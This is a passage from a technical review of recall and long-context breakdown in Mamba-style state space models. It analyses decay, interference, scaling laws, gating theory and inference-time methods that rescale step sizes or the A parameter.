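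To test for collapse, they gave each model a million newlines. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity rose to more than twice the highest value within the training length. The shortest training length without a collapse followed a straight line:

T = 5.172 S − 4.469.

The paper prints the formula without units, but the published state sizes make sense if S is in millions of numbers and T is in thousands of tokens. The 370-million-parameter model has 48 layers, with 32 heads per layer and 64 × 128 numbers per head, so its state holds 12.6 million numbers. Chen and colleagues list 12.9 million. With S = 12.9, the formula gives 66.7 − 4.5 = 62.2, so the model would need training sequences of about 62,000 tokens.

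| Mamba-2 model | State size (millions) | Training length from the formula (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 36M | 0.8 | −300 |
| 47M | 1.6 | 3,800 |
| 85M | 2.4 | 7,900 |
| 130M | 4.8 | 20,400 |
| 370M | 12.9 | 62,200 |
| 780M | 19.3 | 95,400 |

The negative value for the smallest model shows that the line cannot hold for small states. Chen and colleagues report that the 780M model still collapsed at training lengths below 128,000 tokens, but they lacked the resources to train it on longer sequences. This is consistent with the predicted 95,400 if the longest length they tried was about 64,000. For the released models, the training length the formula requires is much longer than the 2,000 or 8,000 tokens that different sources report, which is consistent with their breakdown.

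The second law relates recall to state size. For each size, Chen and colleagues looked for the longest text in which a model trained on ordinary text could retrieve a five-digit passkey with more than 95 percent accuracy. This length grew exponentially with state size. For the 370M model, the fitted curve gives about 258,000 tokens, and the best checkpoint was nearly perfect at 256,000. But 256,000 tokens was also the longest text tested, so the model's true limit may be higher and the last point on the curve too low.

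This model's recall length is about four times the training length at which the collapse disappears, so learning to forget did not prevent it from remembering one item for a very long time. However, the model can largely ignore the repeated filler in this test.

Chen and colleagues explain the exponential law with a counting argument. The text contains a fixed amount of information, while the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of entries in the state. But a five-digit code takes only 17 bits, and even the smallest of these states has hundreds of thousands of numbers, so capacity in this sense was not scarce. Recall seems more likely to be limited by how well the model protects the code from decay and interference, and the counting argument does not show how that should depend on state size.

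Other features of the experiment make both laws less certain:

- **Model size.** The models with larger states also have more parameters, and mostly more layers. The laws could partly reflect the size of the whole model. In the picture experiments by Rathjens and colleagues, changing the state size had no effect on the length at which accuracy collapsed.
- **States carried over.** During training, each sequence began with the final state of the one before, in chains of 12. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that training of this kind can stop the breakdown even with sequences of 2,048 tokens. A model of this size may therefore not need sequences of 62,000 tokens.
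- **The newline prompt.** Text made entirely of newlines is unlike the training data. Two other recurrent models, RWKV-6 and HGRN-2, had rising perplexity on it well before they reached their training length. The measured threshold may partly reflect how a model reacts to unusual text.
- **Choice of checkpoint.** The researchers kept the checkpoint that did best on passkey retrieval. Checkpoints with almost the same loss could differ greatly on this test, so the recall law describes the best result they found, not the typical one.

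The linear law still supports the conclusion that larger models need more varied or longer training contexts to remain stable. It is weaker evidence that state size alone sets the threshold.

### Too many facts in a short text

Interference should also appear in short texts if they contain enough facts. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, using associative recall in an instruction-tuned Falcon Mamba 7B. Every prompt had 1,200 tokens, well within the model's training length. They varied the number of key-value pairs from 15 to 160 and filled the remaining space with padding.

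With few pairs, the model answered slightly more than 80 percent of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell as the number of pairs increased, until the model could recall only a few of them. The text length stayed the same, so it cannot explain the decline.

Decay could still contribute. If the model takes larger steps on facts than on padding, as a selective layer should, 160 pairs produce a larger ΣΔ than 15 pairs in a text of the same length, so the state retains less of its earlier content.

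A second experiment gives clearer evidence of limited capacity. Ben-Kish and colleagues trained two-layer Mamba models on texts of 384 tokens with up to 128 facts, varying the number of channels and the size of each channel's state. Models with larger states recalled more facts, but none recalled all 128, even though they were trained on this exact task. More training on texts of this length would not obviously help, since the training already favored learning the right decay.

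A crowded state makes recall gradually less accurate, even within the training length, and a larger state helps. The breakdown of the released Mamba-2 models on long inputs, by contrast, is abrupt and also occurs on text without content. According to Chen and colleagues, it becomes more likely with a larger state. Both failures involve too much material in the state, but enlarging the state to reduce the first can make the second more likely.

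### Different models or different heads?

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Ben-Kish and colleagues measured ΣΔ in Mamba-130M, in the layers responsible for distant information. Chen and colleagues measured retention in Mamba-2 370M, in heads whose state exploded. The smaller model's state has about 0.6 million numbers, calculated from its dimensions, and the larger model's has 12.9 million. These two measurements are not enough to show that small states forget too much and large ones too little.

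State size does not cleanly separate models that forget too much from models that forget too little. Mamba-130M has a smaller state than any model in the scaling experiment, yet on 64,000 tokens its perplexity was almost as bad as random guessing. Chen and colleagues also report that the original Mamba models fail at passkey retrieval in the same way as Mamba-2, a failure they describe as an inability to forget. Either the linear law does not apply to Mamba, or over-retention is not the only cause of a breakdown.

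The architectures differ in how they can combine retention and forgetting. Mamba-2 has only one decay rate per head, so a head that decays slowly must keep all its content for a long time, including content that would be better forgotten.

Ye and colleagues provide another hint of a difference between Mamba and Mamba-2. Their method for extending a model's reach acts only on global channels, which are those whose retention exceeds a threshold, and they chose the threshold by its results on LongBench-E. The best value was 0.05 for a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model and 10^−30 for a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model. Over 2,000 tokens, these thresholds correspond to time constants of about 670 and 29 tokens respectively. The method therefore worked best in Mamba when it included channels that forget quickly, and in Mamba-2 when it was limited to slower ones. The threshold is only a rough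 guide, however, because a range of other values worked nearly as well for Mamba-2.

The method improved both models, but this does not prove that both were forgetting too much. It skips tokens with small step sizes, so these tokens neither decay the old state nor write anything new to it. Skipping them should help whether a model forgets too much or too little.

Both problems can also occur in the same model. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu traced changes in Mamba-2 130M's state to particular heads, while most others remained normal. *Mamba Modulation* reports that in a larger Mamba-2 model, the largest state norms grow on long inputs while the smallest shrink. Some heads could therefore lose distant facts while others accumulate enough old content to disrupt the output.

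The evidence favours a different cause for each symptom. Decay explains why the long-range channels lose old tokens, and a model with only this problem would behave like a sliding window. Old content that remains in the state better explains why the released Mamba-2 models lose recent tokens, because removing it restores low perplexity. Interference between stored items is a less certain cause of the damage, since the same heads explode on a prompt of identical tokens.

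### A test to separate the explanations

A direct test would run one model twice, ending both runs with the same 2,000 tokens, which include a passkey. In the longer run, the model processes 14,000 other tokens first. In the shorter run, it starts those 2,000 tokens with an empty state. A model that breaks down at the longer length retrieves the passkey only in the shorter run.

The researchers would then repeat the long run twice, making one change each time. First, they would replace the decay factors over the last 2,000 tokens with those from the short run, leaving the writes and the inherited state unchanged. If the model then recovered the passkey, the long run had been erasing recent tokens too quickly. Second, they would keep the long run's decay factors and writes but empty the slowest heads just before the last 2,000 tokens. If this change restored the passkey, old content had been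 interfering with recall.

To test the loss of old information, the researchers would place a passkey near the beginning of the long text. They would then raise the decay factors of the long-range channels until retention over 16,000 tokens matched the original retention over the training length, again without changing the writes. Better recall would show that decay had been the limit, while worse recall would point to interference. Running all three versions on Mamba and Mamba-2 models with equal state sizes and training lengths would show whether the architectures fail for different reasons.

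## How much decay does retrieval need?

Decay weakens the item a model has to retrieve, but it also weakens everything that interferes with that item. *On the Importance of Gating*, a 2026 study by researchers at Apple and Harvard, analyses both effects in a model simple enough to be described by explicit formulas. It also reports that when decay is fast, a model can spend a long time during training memorizing answers before it learns to look them up in the text.

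### A retrieval task with a shortcut

The task uses P fixed random vectors of dimension d, each with a usual label of +1 or −1. Each example lists ℓ vectors with their labels, and each label flips from its usual value with probability ε. The example then repeats one of the listed vectors without its label, as the query. The model must give the label that this vector had in the list, even if it was flipped.

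A model can always answer correctly by finding the vector in the list and copying its label. It can also take a shortcut by memorizing the usual labels in its weights and ignoring the list, which gives the right answer with probability 1 − ε, or 90 percent of the time for ε = 0.1.

### One head with one decay rate

The model is a single Mamba-2 head without most of its learned parts. The step size is always 1, and A is −e^λ, where λ is a learned number that the researchers call the gating parameter. An item s positions before the query has the retention

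α = exp(−s e^λ) = exp(−s/τ), with τ = e^(−λ),

so τ is the time constant. Let z_t be the t-th listed vector with its label attached, and q the query with a zero in place of the label. The head computes

h = q + Σ_t α_t (q · z_t) z_t,

which adds each listed item to the query in proportion to its retention and its similarity to the query. A set of output weights, all zero at first, turns h into a prediction. One of them, v, reads the label that the head has retrieved. The rest read the vector itself and can store its usual label, and u measures how strongly they do so. Training changes only λ and the output weights.

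### Why fast decay favours memorization

The first result assumes short lists and vectors that are exactly perpendicular to one another, so the other items do not interfere. The score for the right answer is then

(1 + α) η u + α v,

where η is −1 if the label has flipped and 1 otherwise. The memorization term, (1 + α)ηu, helps on ordinary labels and hurts on flipped ones. The retrieval term, αv, always helps.

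At the start of training, the retrieval term grows at a rate of α²/2. The memorized part, (1 + α)u, grows at (1 + α)²(1 − 2ε)/(2P). Retention enters the first rate squared because decay weakens both the signal that trains v and the effect of v on the output. The second rate contains 1/P because a vector's stored label improves only when that vector is the query, whereas every example trains v. For small α, the two rates are equal at

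α* ≈ √((1 − 2ε)/P).

With P = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, α* is √0.0008, or about 0.028. An item 100 tokens back has this retention if the time constant is 100/ln(1/0.028), or about 28 tokens. Retrieval grows faster than memorization from the start if the time constant is longer than this, and slower if it is shorter. For an item 1,000 tokens back, the critical time constant is about 280 tokens. Retrieval can therefore grow faster even when 97 percent of the item has decayed, but only because nothing else in the list interferes with it.

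A model that starts by memorizing does not stay there for ever. Its errors on flipped labels keep pushing v upwards, at a rate proportional to α. A larger v in turn makes slower decay worthwhile, so training raises α, and v grows faster still. The slow part is the beginning: α has grown noticeably only once v reaches about 1/ln(1/α), which takes a time of order

T ~ 1/(α ln(1/α)).

The proof drops smaller terms from the training equations and holds for small initial values of α. If b = s/τ is the distance to the item in time constants, the escape time is e^b/b. For an item 100 tokens back, shortening the time constant from 20 to 10 tokens raises b from 5 to 10 and makes the escape about 74 times as long. A model that can learn retrieval in principle might therefore not learn it within any affordable training run.

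The researchers checked both formulas by training the one-head model with 32 vectors and very short lists of eight items. Whether α started above or below the critical value determined which term was larger after 25 training steps, and escape times followed the predicted curve.

### Why long lists need some decay

The second result removes the shortcut. The labels are random and the supply of vectors is unlimited, so there is nothing to memorize. The vectors are also no longer exactly perpendicular, so every distractor adds a little noise. For a query vector of length 1, the probability of a wrong answer about an item at distance s is

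Φ(−α_s √(d/N)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and N is the sum of the squared retentions of all the distractors.

Without decay, N is the number of distractors, ℓ − 1. For vectors of 128 numbers, the error is 2 percent with 33 items in the list, 16 percent with 129 and 36 percent with 1,024. As the list gets longer, the error approaches 50 percent, which is the same as guessing. With decay, N levels off at about τ/2, like the interference calculated in the previous section, so the model can still retrieve recent items from a list of any length. At a given error rate, it can retrieve items up to a distance of order τ log(d/τ), provided that τ is much smaller than d.

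This distance does not simply grow with the time constant, because slower decay preserves the distractors too. For d = 128, a very long list and an error of at most 10 percent, the error formula gives these limits:

| Time constant τ | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest retrievable item | 14 | 21 | 29 | 23 | 4 | none |

The error in retrieving an item s positions back is lowest when the time constant is about 2s, which leaves 61 percent of the item in the state. With the best time constant, the maximum distance for retrieval at a given error is proportional to the vector length d. For example, retrieving an item 100 positions back with 10 percent error requires vectors of about 450 numbers and a time constant of about 200.

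That time constant is well above the 28 tokens needed for retrieval to lead in the earlier example, so a single decay rate can satisfy both requirements for one known distance. The two requirements conflict when a model trains on short lists and is then used on long ones. Slower decay always makes retrieval easier to learn in training, but it retains too many distractors on the longer lists.

The long-list analysis treats λ as fixed, although real models can change it. In one of the experiments below, the median time constant across heads went from 21,000 tokens to 12,000 over 200,000 training steps in the slowest model, from 297 to 315 in another and from 17 to 14 in a third. The order of the models stayed the same, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that heads keep much of their initial decay.

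### Early keys and late keys

*On the Importance of Gating* then tests the theory on full Mamba-2 models, which do have input-dependent step sizes. The first test uses a fixed dictionary of 10,000 keys and values, each eight tokens long. Each example lists up to 512 pairs, and the model must then give the values of some of the keys. Each token of a value changes at random with probability 0.1, so a model that relies only on having memorized the dictionary gets a whole value right just 43 percent of the time. The researchers trained 24-layer models and varied only the initial decay, by adding the same offset to λ in every head.

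In one version, the questions concerned the first tenth of the keys. With the default initialization, the model was still relying on memorization after 100,000 steps. Models with slower decay learned to retrieve the values almost perfectly, and the slower the decay, the sooner they learned. This is plausible because the longest lists have more than 8,000 tokens, and a head with a time constant of 1,000 tokens, about the slowest at initialization, keeps 0.03 percent of an item over that distance.

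The escape time rose roughly in proportion to the initial decay rate, e^λ. The researchers see this as support for their formula, but it supports only the direction of the predicted effect, not its size. The formula predicts a nearly exponential rise, because α falls exponentially with the decay rate.

In the other version, the questions were about the last tenth of the keys, and the researchers tested the trained models on lists of up to 2,048 pairs. Here the models that started with faster decay kept their accuracy better as the lists grew.

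### Rules whose names change

The second test requires a simple chain of deductions. The prompt gives a starting proposition, a goal and a list of rules of the form "if A, then B", each with a four-digit name. At each turn, the model must name a rule that leads towards the goal. The rules never change and most keep their names, so a model can memorize many answers. But about a tenth of the listed rules get a new random name in each example, and the model has to get those names from the prompt.

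The researchers trained four-layer Mamba-2 models on lists of up to 32 rules and used two tests to distinguish memorizing the rules' names from retrieving the rules from the prompt. The first test left the right rule out of the prompt, so only a model that had memorized its name could answer. The second gave the right rule a new name, so only retrieval worked. Models with fast decay did well on the first test for a long time and badly on the second, while models with slow decay learned to retrieve much earlier. Models with the slowest decay never fully memorized the names.

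The result reversed for long lists. The researchers trained models on at most eight rules, with new names every time and the most relevant rules nearest the question, and tested them on up to 128. Accuracy fell as the lists grew in models with slow decay, but stayed perfect well beyond eight rules in models with fast decay. Because the relevant rule was close to the question, fast decay discarded little that the models needed in this test.

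### Tool calls that name no real tool

The third test is closer to practical use. It extends the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model reads a user's request and a description of available software tools, then must write a correct call to one of them. In the extended version, the prompt can contain many tools, with the most relevant first and therefore farthest from the answer. The researchers took a Mamba-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, already trained on 300 billion tokens, multiplied the decay rate of its heads by a constant, and fine-tuned it on tool calls with up to 24 tools per prompt.

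Models with weakened decay called the right tool moderately more often than the one that kept its pretrained decay. They also hallucinated less, making fewer well-formed calls to tools that were not in the prompt. Stronger decay had the opposite effect. A model that relies on its weights instead of the prompt would be expected to call missing tools, so the result fits the theory. It also suggests that pretraining had not found the best decay for this task.

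Decay made no clear difference to how well the models handled more than 24 tools. All the Mamba models handled longer lists better than a Transformer with 2 billion parameters, which did well only within the training range. But placing the best tool first favours slow decay, so this test was unlikely to reveal its drawbacks. When the researchers used a less reliable search to select the tools, moderate decay worked best, and models with slow decay lost accuracy as the list grew, even though a longer list was more likely to include the right tool.

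### Starting with almost no decay

Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, that slow initial decay helps with copying. They suspected that Mamba's poor copying came from training rather than from the size of its state. They noticed that small Mamba models that failed to copy used only recent tokens, while a hybrid with a single attention layer used the whole string and copied perfectly.

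Their initialization makes a Mamba layer start out much like linear attention. It sets A close to zero, so the decay factors are close to 1. It also sets the step size close to 1, so the layer still writes at full strength, and makes the weights that produce B and C similar, so that related tokens match. For Mamba-2, it also initializes the short convolution to leave its input unchanged.

Trockman and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of these four changes on copying 50-character strings. In Mamba, only the change to A mattered much. In Mamba-2, the changes to A, to B and C, and to the convolution reinforced one another, and many of the models reached 100 percent accuracy.

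Models with the new initialization also used their state better. A Mamba-2 with 32 numbers per channel copied about as well as a default one with 512. Default models struggled to learn strings of 1,000 characters, while the modified ones learned strings of around 4,000. On associative recall, the limit rose from about 900 to at least 1,800. Some failures that look like a lack of capacity therefore result from training.

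The strings were random, so these models had no fixed answers to memorize, and competition with memorization cannot explain why slow decay helped here. The weaker training signal for distant items can explain it, because a weaker signal slows the learning of retrieval even when there is no shortcut.

Models with slow decay often worked at twice their training length but, as the theory predicts, not at lengths far beyond it. Trockman and colleagues also found a layer with almost no decay in an ordinary pretrained Mamba, and initializing every layer of a new model with that layer's weights made copying easier to learn. Nearly permanent memory can therefore help a model, although Chen and colleagues blame it for over-retention in Mamba-2.

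A layer can use different decay rates for different parts of its state. Wang and colleagues fixed the decay factor of one state entry per channel at 1 and let the others decay as usual. In a two-layer Mamba, this raised associative recall accuracy from 81.8 to 94.7 percent with 128 pairs and from 36.0 to 56.4 percent with 256.

### The same trade-off in larger models

*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) compares DeltaNet with Gated DeltaNet at 1.3 billion parameters. DeltaNet is a recurrent model without decay that removes some of what its state holds at an address before writing new content there. Gated DeltaNet adds an input-dependent decay factor to this rule. The table gives the percent accuracy for retrieving a passkey from 8,000 tokens of filler and a number from 4,000 tokens of real essays.

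| Model | Passkey in filler, 8k | Number in essays, 4k |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, no decay | 98.8 | 18.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.4 | 56.2 |

Adding decay to DeltaNet lowered its retrieval score by 7 points in the filler but raised it by more than 70 in the essays. DeltaNet can retrieve from filler without decay, but essays fill its state with competing content that it cannot clear quickly. Mamba-2 does worse than Gated DeltaNet on both tests although both have decay, so the way a model writes to its state also matters.

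### What selection could add

The theory leaves out most of what makes these models selective. Its head applies the same decay rate to every token, its vectors are random, and it cannot learn B, C or the step size. A distractor therefore decays the existing state as much as the item the model needs does, and enters the state just as strongly.

Selection can reduce both problems by giving distractors step sizes near zero. If a layer does this for 99 of every 100 tokens, the distances in the earlier table count only the remaining tokens, so a reach of 29 items becomes about 2,900 tokens. The theory is best read as a limit on how many competing items a head can keep distinct, rather than on distance in text.

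Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, describe using near-zero steps as freezing time, and prove that it can preserve a token's influence in a text of any length. But to freeze time at the right moment, a layer needs information about which token matters. Huang and colleagues tested one-layer models on recalling the fifth of 50 random tokens. Mamba was always right when each token came with its position, but only 8 percent of the time without it. A model with fixed decay also scored 8 percent, even with positions, so the task required both an adjustable decay and a signal for adjusting it.

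Training can produce such a gate when the irrelevant items are recognizable. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-layer Mamba that classifies a query from labelled examples, some of which contain a misleading pattern and an unreliable label. The paper proves that the trained layer gives the misleading examples almost no weight. The guaranteed minimum weight of each clean example is half that of the next clean example after it. Under suitable conditions, the model stays accurate even if nearly all the examples are misleading, whereas the same layer without a gate is guaranteed to be accurate only until the misleading share reaches one half.

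This task is easier than retrieval because any nearby clean example of the right kind is enough. The gate also didn't completely skip corrupted examples in a test on real film reviews. With six of the eight examples corrupted, Mamba's accuracy was 74.1 percent when the corrupted examples were farthest from the query and 72.0 percent when they were nearest. Their position would have made little difference if the gate had skipped them completely.

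In the phone-book experiment by Yarden and colleagues, the signal arrived too late for some of the layers that needed it. Replacing the entire representation of the ten digits with the one from the marked prompt also corrects B and C, but it improved accuracy in nearly the same pattern across layers as replacing only the step sizes, which suggests that the step sizes are the main fault. Yarden and colleagues suggest that this fault may arise because ordinary training rewards local prediction too much, or because a layer needs more than the current token's representation to decide what to store.

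## Can rescaling the decay of a trained model extend its recall?

Multiplying the step size Δ or the transition parameter A by a constant at inference changes how fast a trained model forgets without retraining its weights. MambaExtend (Azizi et al.) rescales Δ, while *Mamba Modulation* proposes rescaling A. Both can keep perplexity low on inputs up to 32 times the training length. There is less evidence that they improve recall, and most of it comes from models with scaling factors fitted to the retrieval task itself.

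### One factor for every step size

Rescaling the decay is based on positional interpolation in transformers, which multiplies each token's position by P/P′, where P is the training length and P′ the length of the input, so that no position exceeds those in training. Mamba has no positions, but its accumulated step size ΣΔ also grows with the input. Azizi and colleagues confirmed this growth in every layer of Mamba-1.4B and tried the simplest remedy, multiplying every Δ in the model by the same number s.

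For a model trained on 2,000 tokens and given an input of 32,000, s = 1/16 would bring ΣΔ and the retention of the first token back to their training range. The best value of s lowered perplexity from about 268 to 23.5, and both smaller and larger values gave higher perplexity. Perplexity at 2,000 tokens is about 4, which suggests that a large ΣΔ is not the model's only problem.

A single factor s multiplies every time constant in the model by 1/s, even in channels that need a short memory. With s = 1/16, a channel whose state decayed within 10 tokens now takes 160, so it mixes the current phrase with several earlier sentences. The best s is therefore a compromise between channels that need a longer memory and those that need a short one. Interpolation also only partly helps transformers. In TinyLlama-1.1B, it lowered perplexity at 32,000 tokens from 2,685 to 169.

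### A factor for each layer

ΣΔ differs greatly between layers, so MambaExtend gives each layer its own factor, for a total of 24 in Mamba-130M and 48 in Mamba-1.4B. Azizi and colleagues fitted these factors, in a step called calibration, using 20 texts of the same length as the test inputs, and left all other weights unchanged.

One calibration method is ordinary gradient descent, restricted to the scaling factors. The other needs no gradients. It adds 0.1 to randomly chosen factors, subtracts 0.1 from the rest, and measures the model's loss. It then swaps the additions and subtractions and measures the loss again. The difference between the two losses gives a rough slope for every factor at once, which the method uses to adjust each factor slightly in the direction estimated to lower the loss. It repeats this for 50 rounds. The slopes are noisy because each one also includes the effect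 of changing all the other factors, but this method uses much less memory than gradient descent. On Mamba-130M, the two methods gave nearly the same perplexity: 5.11 with gradients and 5.03 without at 8,000 tokens, and 4.79 with and 4.84 without at 16,000.

The table shows perplexity on the Pile after calibration without gradients.

| Input length | Mamba-130M | Mamba-1.4B | Mamba2-780M |
|---|---|---|---|
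| 2k | 7.06 | 4.31 | 4.59 |
| 4k | 6.18 | 3.78 | 3.95 |
| 8k | 5.03 | 3.48 | 3.89 |
| 16k | 4.84 | 3.62 | 4.25 |
| 32k | 5.16 | 4.81 | 5.56 |
| 64k | 5.72 | 6.93 | 5.00 |

Without calibration, all three models had broken down by 64,000 tokens, with perplexities between 378 and 46,592. At 32,000 tokens, separate factors for each layer reduced Mamba-1.4B's perplexity to 4.81, compared with 23.5 for the best single factor. Calibration changed almost nothing at 2,000 tokens, as one would expect at the models' training length.

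Calibration took up to 20.9 times less time and up to 3.87 times less memory than fine-tuning for DeciMamba, the token-skipping method of Ben-Kish and colleagues. But each input length needs its own set of scaling factors, so a conversation that grows from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens would have to switch sets along the way, while still using a state that the model built under the earlier ones.

Azizi and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smaller ΣΔ. In Mamba-1.4B at 32,000 tokens, ΣΔ was especially large in the last few layers before calibration, and calibration clearly reduced it there. This fits the view that the model was forgetting too much. However, they summarise each layer by a norm over all its channels, which mostly reflects the channels with the largest steps and is a poor measure of the few that carry distant information. Since a smaller Δ also weakens every write to the state,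 calibration might instead help by reducing the output of layers that have started to malfunction.

*QMambaExtend* applies the method to quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits. It makes a weaker claim about the cause, that the failure "may be attributed to" step sizes outside the training range. It reports the same extension from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, with up to 2.1 times less memory for the weights.

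### State norms and the case for scaling A

*Mamba Modulation* points out that some of MambaExtend's calibrated factors are greater than 1. Such a factor makes a layer forget faster, which should make things worse if the model already forgets too much. The paper therefore looks for the cause in the size of the state.

Their theorem describes a state with fixed decay factors that receives random, independent writes. Consider one entry with decay factor λ, and let σ² be the average square of a write. A write made i tokens ago has shrunk by λ^i, so its square has shrunk by λ^(2i). Products of different writes average to zero, which leaves the sum of the squares. On a long input, the expected square of the entry approaches

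σ²(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − λ²).

For the whole state, the theorem averages 1/(1 − λ²) over all entries, and this average grows without limit as the decay factors approach 1. For an entry with a long time constant τ, 1/(1 − λ²) is about τ/2, so an entry with a time constant of 2,000 tokens settles at about √1,000, or 32, times the size of a typical write. As with the identical writes of the newline prompt, an entry can keep growing well beyond the training length only if its time constant is at least comparable to that length.

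*Mamba Modulation* also concludes that the state vanishes when the decay factors approach zero, but this rests on an error in an integral. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and λ, the average of 1/(1 − λ²) is

(1/(2λ)) ln((1 + λ)/(1 − λ)),

whereas the paper has (1/(2λ)) ln(1/(1 − λ²)). For λ = 0.5, the correct value is 1.10 and the paper's formula gives 0.29. A value below 1 is impossible, because the newest write is always in the state at full size. Fast decay shortens the state's memory but does not empty it.

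The researchers then measured state norms in Mamba2-1.3B on PG-19 books. The largest norm was about 160 for inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, then jumped to 876 at 8,000 and levelled off at around 1,200 from 16,000. The smallest norm fell from 0.003 at 1,000 tokens to 0.0002 at 64,000. The breakdown began at the same point as the jump, with perplexity rising from 10.5 at 4,000 tokens to 25.5 at 8,000.

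The theorem cannot explain a jump of this size. If the decay factor and the typical size of the writes stay constant, doubling the length of the text multiplies the norm of a state by at most √2 when the writes are random, and by at most 2 when they are all identical. The measured norm grew more than fivefold, so the writes or the decay factors must have changed. This agrees with the exploding B_t that Chen and colleagues found in another Mamba-2 model. The largest norm also does not track the later damage, since it hardly changed between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens while perplexity rose another 13-fold.

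### The comparison on PG-19

To test their proposal, the researchers used MambaExtend's gradient-free calibration but applied the scaling factors to A. They write A as a positive number and the decay factor as exp(−ΔA), so multiplying A by more than 1 makes the model forget faster. The table shows part of their perplexity comparison on PG-19. DeciMamba and LongMamba, the method of Ye and colleagues, both skip tokens.

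| Model and treatment | 2K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1.4B, untreated | 9.67 | 17.46 | 59.77 | 444.09 |
| DeciMamba | 11.45 | 19.83 | 24.85 | 28.48 |
| One constant factor on A | 44.68 | 63.51 | 75.86 | 114.44 |
| Calibrated factors on Δ | 4.69 | 3.55 | 5.31 | 1,648 |
| Calibrated factors on A | 5.31 | 6.88 | 14.94 | 19.13 |
| Mamba2-1.3B, untreated | 9.52 | 115.65 | 634.32 | 1,479.45 |
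| LongMamba | 10.12 | 11.61 | 12.81 | 13.55 |
| One constant factor on A | 11.12 | 12.71 | 12.85 | 13.22 |
| Calibrated factors on Δ | 4.34 | 5.00 | 14.94 | 27.50 |
| Calibrated factors on A | 4.38 | 3.28 | 4.03 | 4.72 |

In Mamba2-1.3B, scaling A gave much lower perplexity than scaling Δ at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. In Mamba-1.4B, scaling Δ was better up to 32,000 tokens but failed completely at 64,000.

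The calibrated rows are probably not comparable with the others. At 2,000 tokens, both kinds of calibration roughly halved perplexity, an improvement of about one bit per token. Fitting 48 factors to 20 texts is unlikely to achieve this at the length for which training had already optimised the entire model. When Azizi and colleagues calibrated Mamba-1.4B for 2,000 tokens of the Pile, perplexity fell only from 4.34 to 4.31.

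Their own PG-19 results for this model also differ greatly from those in *Mamba Modulation*. With calibrated Δ, they report 14.0 at 16,000 tokens, 14.3 at 32,000 and 16.1 at 64,000, while *Mamba Modulation* reports 3.55, 5.31 and 1,648 for the same method. Up to 32,000 tokens, the *Mamba Modulation* figures look more like the Pile results in the earlier table. This could be because the calibrated and uncalibrated rows come from different texts or different ways of averaging.

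Perplexity growth between 2,000 and 64,000 tokens is a fairer basis for comparing the methods. In Mamba2-1.3B, perplexity grows by a factor of 155 without treatment, 6.3 with calibrated Δ, 1.34 with LongMamba, 1.19 with A multiplied by a single constant, and 1.08 with calibrated A. Calibrated A is still the most stable, but its lead over LongMamba and the single constant is small.

The constant factor is in some ways the more informative result, because it involves no fitting to texts of the target length. The table does not give its value, but a separate experiment on ProofPile, a collection of mathematical text, used factors of 2 and 3. If the factor here was similar and multiplied A itself, every head's state decayed two or three times as fast as before. Applying the constant factor to Mamba-2 kept perplexity between 11 and 13 at all lengths, though it raised perplexity slightly at 2,000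 tokens. This result agrees with the forced-forgetting experiments of Chen and colleagues.

Mamba-1.4B responded differently. Scaling A by one constant factor more than quadrupled its perplexity at 2,000 tokens and was still harmful at 32,000, but helped at 64,000. Reducing Δ, which slows forgetting, helped at 32,000 tokens of the Pile. This is only weak evidence that the two architectures err in opposite directions, because a smaller Δ also shrinks the layer's output.

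### Why both scalings give a layer the same memory

The effect on the output follows from the update rule. If a layer multiplies Δ by s, its state follows

h_t = exp(sΔ_t A) h_(t-1) + sΔ_t B_t x_t.

If it multiplies A by s instead, call the state k. It follows

k_t = exp(sΔ_t A) k_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t.

The decay factors are identical, and only the writes differ. Both states are zero at the start. If h_(t-1) = s k_(t-1), then

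h_t = exp(sΔ_t A) s k_(t-1) + sΔ_t B_t x_t = s k_t,

so h is s times k at every token. The readout multiplies the state by C_t, which carries the factor s over to the output. Scaling Δ by s is therefore the same as scaling A by s and then multiplying the scan's output by s. The zero-order hold, the more exact rule for the writes, leads to the same result.

For the same inputs and the same s, the two methods thus retain the same fraction of every earlier token. The ratio between a stored passkey and the interference around it is also the same. Only the size of the output differs, and neither method keeps it at its original value. With s = 0.1, all time constants become ten times as long. If the writes are random and the text is long enough, the state becomes about 3.2 times larger when A is scaled and about 3.2 times smaller when Δ is scaled.

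In Mamba, a change in size matters because it changes how much the layer contributes to the rest of the network. Mamba-2 normalises the layer's output, which should remove most of this effect when all heads in a layer share one factor. Some of the effect remains because the released code adds a weighted copy of the input x_t to the scan's output before normalising, and s changes the balance between the two. The two methods should still behave more alike in Mamba-2 than in Mamba, but at 64,000 tokens Mamba2-1.3B had a perplexity of 27.5 with one and 4.72 with the other.

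Chance in the calibration could account for some of this gap. Setting every factor to 1 reproduces the untreated model, so a successful search should not do much worse than the untreated model. With calibrated Δ, Mamba-1.4B scored 1,648 at 64,000 tokens, far worse than the untreated model's 444, so the search must have failed. Mamba-2.8B with calibrated Δ improved from 87 at 32,000 tokens to 60 at 64,000, which also suggests that chance played a part.

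The search settings make such failures likely. Azizi and colleagues describe starting each factor at a random value between 0 and 1, and *Mamba Modulation* uses their settings. If the two losses in a round differ by 1, each factor moves by 0.005, so 50 such rounds can move it by at most 0.25. Unless the losses differ by much more, the final factors stay close to their random starting values. Repeating both searches from several starting points would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

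But chance cannot explain the results with constant factors, where nothing is fitted. On ProofPile, multiplying A by 2 or 3 gave lower perplexity than multiplying Δ by the same number. The difference in output size may be responsible, particularly in Mamba, or the researchers may not have scaled A itself.

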